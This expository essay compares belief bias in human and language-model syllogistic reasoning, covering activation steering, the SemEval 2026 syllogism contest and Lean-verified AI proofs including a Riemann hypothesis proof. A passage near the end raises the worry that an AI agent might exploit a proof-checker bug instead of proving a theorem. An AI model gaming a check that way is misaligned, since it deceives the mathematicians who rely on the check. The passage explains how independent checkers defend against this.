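Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière, in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), trained a network from scratch on short programs with lines such as "a = 5", "b = a" and "c = b". The network had to give the value of a variable, sometimes by following a chain of up to four steps past irrelevant lines. At first it guessed, then it learned a shortcut that favoured early lines, and finally it learned to follow the chain. By then it was using its internal activity as a memory with addresses, much like the table of cells that illustrates designation.

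These findings partly support both Fodor and Pylyshyn and the connectionists. Fodor and Pylyshyn can point out that networks that had to handle variables developed a mechanism for doing so. But the mechanism came from training, and the architecture did not guarantee it, which fits the connectionist view. The network's earlier reliance on a shortcut shows that the same architecture can also work unsystematically.

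Whether a language model is a physical symbol system depends partly on the level at which one describes it. Haugeland points out that one physical object can be several machines at once, at different levels of description. The computer that runs the network easily qualifies because it is general-purpose. But David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau warned in 1994 that if any signal in a computer counts as a symbol, the sufficiency claim becomes trivial. Newell and Simon were making a claim about how an intelligent system is organised, not only that some computer could run it.

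A language model's written text is a better candidate for a physical symbol system than the mechanisms inside its network. The model can produce new expressions, refer back to earlier ones, and carry out an instruction it has written for itself. The internal mechanisms that Yang's and Wu's teams found keep track of a few variables in short patterns and programs, whereas Newell and Simon required that a symbol be able to designate any expression.

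## People and language models judging syllogisms

The constitutive reading holds that reasoning consists in handling symbols by their form. If so, changing the subject of an argument should not change anyone's judgement of its validity. Psychologists have tested this on people since the 1920s, and AI researchers now run much the same test on language models. Both groups use valid and invalid arguments, some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example of each combination.

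| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so anyone who judges by form alone will give them the same verdict. The argument about roses has a true conclusion, but it has the same fault as the one about John Paul II.

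A *content effect* is the change in a reasoner's judgement of validity caused by how believable or familiar the content is. It can be calculated as the average of two differences in accuracy. For valid arguments, the difference is the accuracy on believable conclusions minus the accuracy on unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the subtraction is reversed, because an unbelievable conclusion helps people get the answer right. The content effect is 0 if believability makes no difference and 100 points if the reasoner judges by believability alone. Random guessing also scores about 0, so a low content effect does not show good reasoning.

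### Cigarettes and police dogs

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic four short passages each, written like articles on current affairs, and asked whether a conclusion followed. The instructions were to assume everything in the passage was true and to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

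One passage contained the premises "No cigarettes are inexpensive" and "Some addictive things are inexpensive". The easily believed conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes follows from these premises, but the hard-to-believe conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive does not. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises reverses which conclusion follows, which gives the other two combinations of validity and believability.

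| Students who accepted the conclusion | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid | 92% | 8% |

The students correctly rejected 8% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 92% of those with unbelievable ones. Believability changed their accuracy by 84 points on invalid arguments and 46 points on valid ones, so the average content effect was 65 points. Validity mattered much less. The students accepted 69% of the valid arguments and 50% of the invalid ones, and that difference came entirely from arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

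Each percentage comes from only 24 answers, so 8% is two students. But later research supports the basic result. In the first experiment of *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016), 157 people were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

### Why people accept bad arguments

One explanation is that people reason well from premises they have misread. Many people seem to take "All A are B" to mean that all B are also A, which Aristotle's conversion rules forbid. In *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*, Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) accounted for 80% of students' decisions by applying rational rules to each student's own reading of the premises. To exclude this explanation, Evans and colleagues used only "No A are B" and "Some A are B", which keep their meaning when the terms are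 swapped. Swapping the terms could therefore not cause an error, yet their students were right on only 27% of the arguments where logic and belief conflicted.

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues compare two other explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. On the *selective scrutiny* account, people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. On the *misinterpreted necessity* account, people do not understand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, so they rely on belief when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion.

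Selective scrutiny fits the 1983 figures better. It predicts that people will accept believable conclusions whether or not they follow from the premises, and the students accepted 92% of them for both valid and invalid arguments. Misinterpreted necessity does not easily explain why belief made a difference of 46 points for the valid arguments, since their conclusions do follow from the premises.

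Robison and Unsworth found, however, that people respond more slowly when logic and belief conflict, which is hard to reconcile with selective scrutiny. If people checked only unbelievable conclusions, they would be slow on those and quick on believable ones. Conflict would make no difference on average, because each group contains one kind of argument where logic and belief agree and one where they conflict. The slowdown fits the model in *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, in which a process based on belief and one based on logic run side by side, and people need extra time when they notice that the two disagree.

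Poddar and colleagues cite a later criticism of the arithmetic. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that differences between percentages are not comparable when they start from different levels. In their view, believable conclusions make people more willing to answer "valid" but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

The 1983 figures show why this is hard to settle. Suppose the students could tell valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not the conclusion was believable, and accepted 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions because they applied a lower standard to such conclusions. In the simplest statistical model of these judgements, they would then have accepted over 99% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions. They accepted 92%, a difference of two students. The reanalysis matters for theories of how belief affects judgements,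 but on either view the content of an argument changes people's verdicts.

### Cards, beer and white bears

The English psychologist Peter Wason found a content effect in a different task. He showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might be A, K, 4 and 7. He asked which cards they needed to turn over to find out whether this rule was true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

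The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule does not require even numbers to have vowels behind them. *Psychology Classics* (2012), an essay on the task, gives the typical results from a 1971 study: about 45% of people pick A and 4, about 35% pick only A, and about 4% pick A and 7.

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine that they were police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was now that anyone drinking beer must be old enough. According to Nautilus, 75% saw that they had to check the beer drinker's age and the young person's drink, which correspond to the A and the 7.

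Familiar content does not always help. In 1972, British subjects did well with a rule about postage on sealed and unsealed letters, but Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that Griggs and Cox could not reproduce this result with Americans. One theory is that people have learned general patterns for reasoning about permission. Another, social contract theory, is that people are good at noticing when someone takes a benefit without meeting its conditions.

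The two versions also set slightly different tasks. With the vowel rule, participants test a claim that may be false, while with the beer rule they look for people breaking a law, and violations don't make a law false. This difference may explain some of the improvement. If so, the card task is weaker evidence than the syllogisms for a pure content effect.

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria put syllogisms to villagers in Central Asia, many of whom could not read. In one, he told them that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Villagers without schooling often declined to answer, saying that they had never been there or that one should speak only about what one has seen. People with even a little schooling usually answered without difficulty.

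Luria took this as a sign that reasoning from bare premises comes with education. But the villagers' refusals were often well reasoned. "I can speak only about what I have seen; I have not seen those bears; so I cannot speak about them" is a valid argument. The villagers lacked, or did not accept, the convention of taking a stranger's premises as given and ignoring everything else. Living under Soviet rule, they may also have thought it unwise to guess when a stranger questioned them.

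### Notation as a way to set beliefs aside

In her 2012 book *Formal Languages in Logic*, Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who criticised the textbook division between form and matter, argues that formal logic exists because people find it hard to set aside what they already believe. Relying on those beliefs is usually sensible, since most problems are easier with more knowledge, but it gets in the way in mathematics or philosophy, where one may need to know what follows from a claim that seems absurd. Formal notation counteracts the habit because someone who replaces the terms with letters and applies rules to the letters has nothing to believe or disbelieve until the calculation is over. On this view, formal reasoning is a learned technique that people carry out partly on paper, like long division.

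Venn's problem about bondholders and shareholders offers some support, since students who had learned symbolic methods did much better on it than the others. But symbols are not enough on their own. In Wason's card task, letters and numbers removed every belief that could interfere, yet people did much worse than on the version about beer. So the benefit must come from notation together with practised rules for using it.

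If Dutilh Novaes is right that people have to learn to reason by form and find it difficult, the constitutive reading describes everyday reasoning poorly. But the mind could show content effects and still be a symbol system. A program would show them if it checked whether a conclusion was on its list of stored beliefs and let the result influence its verdict on the argument. Every step would still depend only on the form of its symbols.

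### The same effect in language models

In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported that language models make mistakes similar to people's on syllogisms and on Wason's card task. They published the work in a journal in 2024. By then it was clear that models make these mistakes, but not why they make them.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten open models on syllogisms about things such as labradors, dogs and canines. The table below shows the results for two of Alibaba's Qwen models when they had to answer at once, with the 1983 students' accuracy in the same terms.

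| Accuracy | Students, 1983 | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 61% | 61% |
| Invalid, believable | 8% | 68% | 91% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 92% | 98% | 97% |
| Content effect (points) | 65 | 34.8 | 21.3 |

The students and the models judged different syllogisms, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The students did worst on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while both models did worst on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

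When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the content effect fell to 9.6 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-14B. In this way they resemble people who work on paper, although the models wrote ordinary sentences.

Stronger models had almost no content effect by the end of 2025. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, half of them with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 99.6% of the time, and its accuracy was 0.9 percentage points lower when validity and believability conflicted than when they agreed. It gave the same verdict on 99% of arguments when nonsense words replaced the real ones. At the other extreme, the small Llama 3.2 3B was 46.9 points less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

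The figure for Llama is misleading, because Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 84 invalid arguments and 58 of the 76 valid ones were in the unbelievable group. A program that always answered "invalid" would be right on 78% of the arguments where validity and believability agree and on 26% of those where they conflict. It would therefore have a "belief bias" of 52 points even though it ignored the arguments' content. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so most of its gap probably comes from a tendency to reject arguments. This does not affect the result for Gemini, which made hardly any mistakes of either kind.

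### Steering a model's verdict

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. Each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers averaged the activations for arguments a model had judged valid and subtracted the average for those it had judged invalid. The difference is the direction in which activations change from "invalid" to "valid" judgments. They calculated a similar direction for plausibility from a task in which the model judged single statements true or false.

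*Steering* means adding such a direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. In some late layers of Qwen2.5-32B, steering with the validity direction reversed nearly all of the model's judgements of validity. Steering with the plausibility direction reversed its judgements of truth just as reliably.

The validity and plausibility directions had a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had little in common with directions for harmlessness or for which of two terms is more general, so the overlap does not come merely from the tasks having two possible answers. Adding the plausibility direction during the validity task changed many verdicts from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity direction could make a model call false statements true.

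The answers changed when the researchers intervened, which is good evidence that the two judgements share a mechanism. This shared mechanism does not fully explain the content effect. Models whose directions were more alike tended to have larger effects, but writing out the reasoning greatly reduced the effect without making the directions any less alike. Something in the written steps must limit the overlap's influence on the answers.

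Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. They subtracted a model's average activations during the plausibility task from its average activations during the validity task, and added the difference to its activations while it judged arguments. The content effect of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made almost as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on what the argument was about.

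They suspect, but did not test, that the confusion comes from training data. Most valid arguments that people write down also have true premises, so a model is seldom trained on one like the argument about golden toasters.

Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, describe research by Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas that points to similar interference in the parts of a network that complete syllogisms. Some attention heads suppress the middle term, and others carry forward the information needed for the conclusion. This circuit works on the pattern of the argument, but other heads that encode beliefs about the world interfere with it. Valentino and colleagues have also steered models away from this bias, using the difference between activations that led to correct answers and those that led to biased ones. Their method needs examples of both kinds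 of answer but no theory of why the bias exists.

### A contest in ignoring content

SemEval, an annual series of language-processing contests, made this problem Task 11 in 2026. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, divided almost evenly among the four cells. One syllogism has the premises that some canines are not fish and that no fish are mammals, and concludes that all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true but does not follow. Systems had to judge new syllogisms in English and, in some parts of the contest, in 12 languages including Swahili and Telugu. Some parts also added irrelevant premises, and systems had to identify the premises that the conclusion depended on.

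For judging validity, the score was

accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + content effect)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and both quantities are in percentage points. The contest calculated the content effect from four gaps. Two compare believable with unbelievable conclusions, as before, and the others compare valid with invalid arguments. The contest ignored the direction of each gap and averaged all four.

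In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on syllogisms that used placeholders instead of the names of real things. The model reached 96.34% accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, so its score was 96.34 ÷ (1 + ln 3.15) = 44.86. In *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that reduces each argument to its mood and figure and checks whether they match one of the 24 traditional valid forms. It scored 100.

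The argument about cigarettes illustrates the lookup method. Its form is "No A are B; some C are B; so some C are not A".

1. B is in both premises but not in the conclusion, so it is the middle term.
2. B is the predicate of both premises, so the argument belongs to the second figure.
3. The statement types are e, i and o, in that order.
4. The mood e-i-o is on the list for the second figure, so the argument is valid.

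If the conclusion is "some A are not C", the premises swap places, because the premise containing the conclusion's predicate comes first by convention. The mood is then i-e-o, which is not on the list. The procedure does not depend on whether cigarettes are addictive.

### What one mistake costs

The difference between scores of 100 and 44.86 comes from only seven mistakes, which the seven-billion-parameter model made on an English test of 191 syllogisms. A single mistake in a cell of 47 arguments lowers that cell's accuracy by 2.1 points. Because the cell is part of two of the four gaps, the average gap rises to 1.06. The score then drops from 100 to 57.68, although overall accuracy is still 99.48%. Li and colleagues report exactly these figures for a stronger model that they do not name. When they corrected it on one argument, its score returned to 100.

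A single mistake has to fall in some cell, so it always looks like a content effect. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated what to expect from a system with no bias at all, whose mistakes fall at random. If its accuracy is a, as a fraction, and each cell has N arguments, its average content effect is about

200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ πN).

For an accuracy of 96.34% and 48 arguments per cell, this comes to about 3.1 points. The model Li and colleagues trained had 2.15, so its result is not evidence of bias. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four of the submissions to the English validity task had a content effect that chance could not easily explain.

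The formula can also give a content effect for a system that ignores content. Akinfaderin and Diallo used language models to translate each argument into logical formulas and a separate solver program to decide whether the conclusion followed. The solver doesn't use the meanings of the words, but the combined system had a content effect of about 26 points on the training data. Its accuracy was about 98% on invalid arguments and only 52% on valid ones, because a mistranslation usually makes a valid argument invalid but seldom makes an invalid one valid. In one case, the translation seems to have turned "There are no humans that are not made of glass" into "No humans are made of glass". Believability made little difference to the results, and nearly all of the 26 points came from the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments.

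### Reading the sentence

Translation was the hard part for most of these systems, as Venn had said it would be for logical machines. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, compared two ways of using Google's Gemini 3 Flash. When the model judged the English arguments by itself, it was right on 98.43%, with a content effect of 2.13. When it only rewrote them in a standard form, and a short program looked up the mood and figure, accuracy was 100%. (In a preliminary comparison, the paper gives 92.1% for the model working from the raw text, and does not explain the difference.)

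The lookup program failed on some arguments in other languages. One was that not every dog is a poodle, every dog is a canine, and so some canines are not poodles. In the French version, "dog" and "canine" both became *chien*, so the program found two terms instead of three and rejected a valid argument. This is the reverse of Aristotle's example about Homer, where one Greek word had two meanings. Having Gemini first convert the logical structure into English raised accuracy across all the languages to 100%.

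Some of the unaided model's mistakes may not have been mistakes. Muhamad and colleagues give this example of Gemini accepting a plausible conclusion that does not follow:

- No bikes are cars. All bikes are vehicles. So some vehicles are bikes.

But if there are any bikes, "All bikes are vehicles" does imply that some vehicles are bikes. This inference follows one of Aristotle's conversion rules, and the contest assumed, as he did, that every term applies to something. The argument is therefore valid, although it doesn't need its first premise. The answer key marked it invalid because the term that the premises share also appears in the conclusion, so it is not a proper syllogism. Kartáč and colleagues found the same pattern in an argument about birds. They attribute six of their own system's ten errors on the English test to such differences between traditional syllogistic and modern logic.

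So a perfect score partly measures agreement with a traditional list, and a system that consults the list has an advantage over one that works out what must be true. For the same reason, the contest is weak evidence that language models still need a separate logic program for simple syllogisms. Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, came within a few answers of a perfect score without one.

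A network can also get everything right without a lookup table. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained a small multilingual network on syllogisms that a program had generated from the rules of syllogistic logic, and penalised it for letting plausibility affect its answers. Muhamad and colleagues' copy of the results lists it with perfect scores on the multilingual arguments and on the English ones with irrelevant premises. During the test, the network relied only on what it had learned in training.

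As with Wason's cards, formal notation helped a small language model only when there was a reliable procedure for using it. Kartáč and colleagues used a Qwen model with four billion parameters to translate arguments into formulas, then passed these to a theorem prover. This combination judged 95.8% of the arguments in their validation set correctly. When the same model judged the formulas itself, accuracy fell to 79.2%, below the 84.2% it reached on ordinary English, and the content effect was also larger. The formulas still contained words such as "computer", so the notation had not removed the content.

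### Beyond single syllogisms

Syllogisms are now too easy to show differences between the best models, and success on them does not carry over to all other reasoning. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2026) built longer arguments out of syllogistic statements. The language models they tested were reasonably good at applying the same rule repeatedly, but struggled to work out the basic rules from complex inferences. Accuracy was nearly perfect on some types of syllogism and much lower on others.

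Revising a conclusion is a different skill. *DERELAB* (2026) tests the kind of reasoning that nonmonotonic logics are designed to model, as when a student stops expecting a Thursday meeting on hearing that the advisor is away. The model starts with a default conclusion and then receives new evidence. When the evidence should have changed its answer from yes to no, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the change only 3.5% of the time on one type of problem. It did much better on problems about properties that a subclass inherits from a larger class. The much smaller Gemma-4-12B had only a slight bias, so neither size nor general ability predicts which models will do well. A table of valid forms would not help, because the default conclusion never followed validly from the premises.

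## Computer-checked proofs found by AI

In the syllogism contest, several teams had a language model rewrite each argument and a simple program check it. Mathematicians now use the same arrangement for research, but with a much stronger program, usually Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. No mathematician can personally verify every result, a "trust bottleneck" that Lean is meant to relieve, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

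### Barbara in Lean

Programming languages sort expressions into *types*, such as whole numbers or text, so that a compiler can reject a program that adds a number to a name. Lean extends this to logic. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression, or *term*, of that type. "If P then Q" is the type of functions that turn any proof of P into a proof of Q. Proving a statement therefore means writing a program of the right type.

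Here is the syllogism Barbara, with its proof on the last line.

```
theorem barbara (Thing : Type) (A B C : Thing → Prop)
    (h₁ : ∀ x, B x → A x) (h₂ : ∀ x, C x → B x) :
    ∀ x, C x → A x :=
  fun x hc => h₁ x (h₂ x hc)
```

The first line introduces some things and three properties they may have. The second names the premises, h₁ for "all B are A" and h₂ for "all C are B", and the third gives the conclusion, "all C are A". The proof is a function that takes any x and a proof hc that x is C. Lean's *kernel*, the small part of the program that ultimately accepts or rejects proofs, checks it from the innermost expression outward.

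1. h₂ turns a proof that x is C into a proof that x is B. Since hc is a proof that x is C, "h₂ x hc" is a proof that x is B.
2. h₁ turns a proof that x is B into a proof that x is A. Step 1 supplies what it needs, so the whole expression is a proof that x is A.
3. The function therefore has the type that the conclusion requires, and the kernel accepts it.

Swapping the two premises in the last line makes the check fail, because h₁ requires a proof that x is B and hc only proves that x is C. The check doesn't depend on whether A means "mortal" or "made of gold". A failed check doesn't show that the statement is false, because the kernel checks only the proof it receives, not whether another proof exists.

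People seldom write such terms by hand and instead use *tactics*, programs that construct the terms for them. *Lean (proof assistant)* gives a one-word proof that "p and q" implies "q and p", using a tactic called "grind". Bugs in a tactic don't put the result at risk, because the kernel checks the finished term. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) argue that this design suits AI well. A language model can propose any term, and a bad one wastes only the time it takes to reject it.

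### AlphaProof

Formal proof was very slow before language models could help. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) recalls that the engineers who verified seL4, an operating-system core, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program. Langley expects language models to change this because, once the statement to be proved is correct, the contents of its proof hardly matter as long as a proof exists.

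Google DeepMind had shown in 2024 how a neural network could learn to find such proofs. Its system, AlphaProof, started with a language model trained on code and mathematics, and then on human-written Lean proofs. A second model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into tens of millions of Lean statements. AlphaProof practised by trying to prove or disprove these statements, choosing one tactic after another and searching through the goals that remained. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the network trained on it, which made similar steps more likely. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated variations of each problem and practised on those.

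A mistranslated problem could still serve as practice, but a mistake in translating a contest problem would have mattered a great deal, so people translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five human contestants solved. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold, though some of the solutions took up to three days and contestants have nine hours. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, according to a timeline on Lean's website.

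Like the Logic Theorist, AlphaProof worked backward from a goal and chose among legal steps. But Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist's rules of thumb themselves, whereas AlphaProof's network learned from human proofs and from its own successes.

### 722 manuscripts and one sign error

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

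OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts did.

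The only mistake was in a paper without Lean code, which is weak evidence that checking prevents errors. A mistake placed in one of the papers at random would have had a 55% chance of being in one without code, even if Lean made no difference. How Lean's kernel works is a better reason to trust a checked proof. A wrong sign in the middle of a proof leaves a term whose type does not match the next step, and the kernel rejects it.

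But a theorem that comes with Lean code has not necessarily been checked. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that for around 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formal versions were unfinished.

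### Whether the statement is the right one

Even a complete formal proof is only as good as the statement it proves. Buzzard gives this Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no two nth powers add up to another nth power when n is 3 or more:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false, although it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed. Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the kernel will reject any attempted proof.

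A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous than one that makes it false. Suppose someone notices the problem with zero and adds a condition on a, but types "a < 0" instead of "a > 0". No natural number is below 0, so the statement is true only because there are no cases to test. The proof checker would accept a one-line proof that has nothing to do with Fermat's Last Theorem.

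The Barbara theorem above has a milder mismatch. When there are no B's, "All B are A" is true in the Lean version but false on the reading of Aristotle that keeps his conversion rules valid. Barbara is valid on both readings, but "All B are A, so some A are B" has no proof in Lean without the added premise that something is B. Type-checking in Lean cannot settle which meaning of "all" is right, because both give well-formed types.

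Anyone who knows Lean can read a one-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. One of Buzzard's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry. The company Axiom has a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. In his view, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is evidence because if one of the groups on the list were defined incorrectly, a real group would probably be missing, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This reasoning does not rule out a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove.

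An error in a definition spreads to everything built on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but fear that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would do lasting damage.

A proof checker also can't determine which statements are worth proving. The kernel gives the same result for a valid proof of the syllogism Barbara as for a valid proof of a 150-year-old conjecture. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI's October results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but AI systems produced that ranking, and no proof in Lean could confirm it.

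What a proof settles can depend on which statement is chosen, as with the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solutions to these equations can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the million-dollar prize problem allows such a force, so the theorem is enough to settle it. Whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force is a separate question, and people have to decide which of the two they want answered.

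### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that versions in ordinary prose had run to more than 250,000 pages.

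This time the statement was easy to trust, because Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics maintained by experts, already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) prints the definition, which says that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the definition excludes that point.

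Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day after the release. Volunteers had checked four things:

- Mathlib's statement is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two separate programs compared them.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

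Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It contains four further theorems, one of which extends the result to a family of related functions.

The fourth check was there because a kernel is a program and can have bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding them, which raised the worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to, but he had supervised Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, along with a proof that con-leche is consistent. The consistency proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. It assumes that set theory is itself consistent, and Gödel's second theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable.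 Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in a little over three minutes on Sutherland's machine. Two older checkers, nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted it, so the result does not rely solely on a checker that Claude wrote for a proof that Claude found.

The theorem is about as certain as mathematics gets, but almost nobody understood why it was true. Within two days, Rubinstein (2026) posted a 265-page draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, which reduces the proof to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Six checkers accepted that version too, but it is still far from an explanation of why the theorem is true.

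In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems checked in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He won't say he knows OpenAI's October results until he has studied them and convinced himself. His standard seems right for understanding but a little harsh for knowledge, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, and most appeals to authority can't be tested that way.

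### Certainty and discovery

These cases could mean either that formal reasoning remains indispensable to machine mathematics, or that machines need it for certainty but can make discoveries without it.

The order of events often favours the second, because the formal version comes after the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) mentions that in May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A complete Lean version followed only in late June. More than half of the October manuscripts had no Lean code when they appeared, and OpenAI promised to add formal versions as it obtained them. Mathematicians use Lean in much the same way, after they have a result. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) explains how to have an AI model verify one's own results.

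Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof also sounds like ordinary mathematical thinking. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which he describes combining two ideas that had worked in a toy setting and looking for the real situation that resembled it. Claude then suggested steps that amazed him, including one that carried over an argument from a simpler kind of number system, where mathematicians had long known the matching result. Analogies like that are not valid inferences, and he could not have used a kernel to choose which one to try.

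The first reading fits long proofs better, because certainty and discovery are hard to separate in them. Suppose each step a model takes is right 99.99% of the time, independently of the others. A proof of 100 steps will then be correct about 99% of the time, but a proof of 100,000 steps will be correct less than once in 20,000 attempts. A model that builds on its own earlier results has to find out which of them are sound, or its later results can fail with the earlier ones, as two October papers failed with a third. Mistakes can also be caught without Lean. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page prose draft by Alessandro Masullo that attempted to prove the same theorem. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

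The second reading therefore fits most of the October results, and the first is strongest for proofs too long for anyone to read. The main unknown is the role of formal checking in training. AlphaProof learned which steps to try from the results of Lean's checks, so even its guesses depended partly on formal checking. OpenAI's model wrote its October papers in ordinary mathematical English, but it may have learned to do so through similar practice, and OpenAI did not explain in its release statement how the model was trained.
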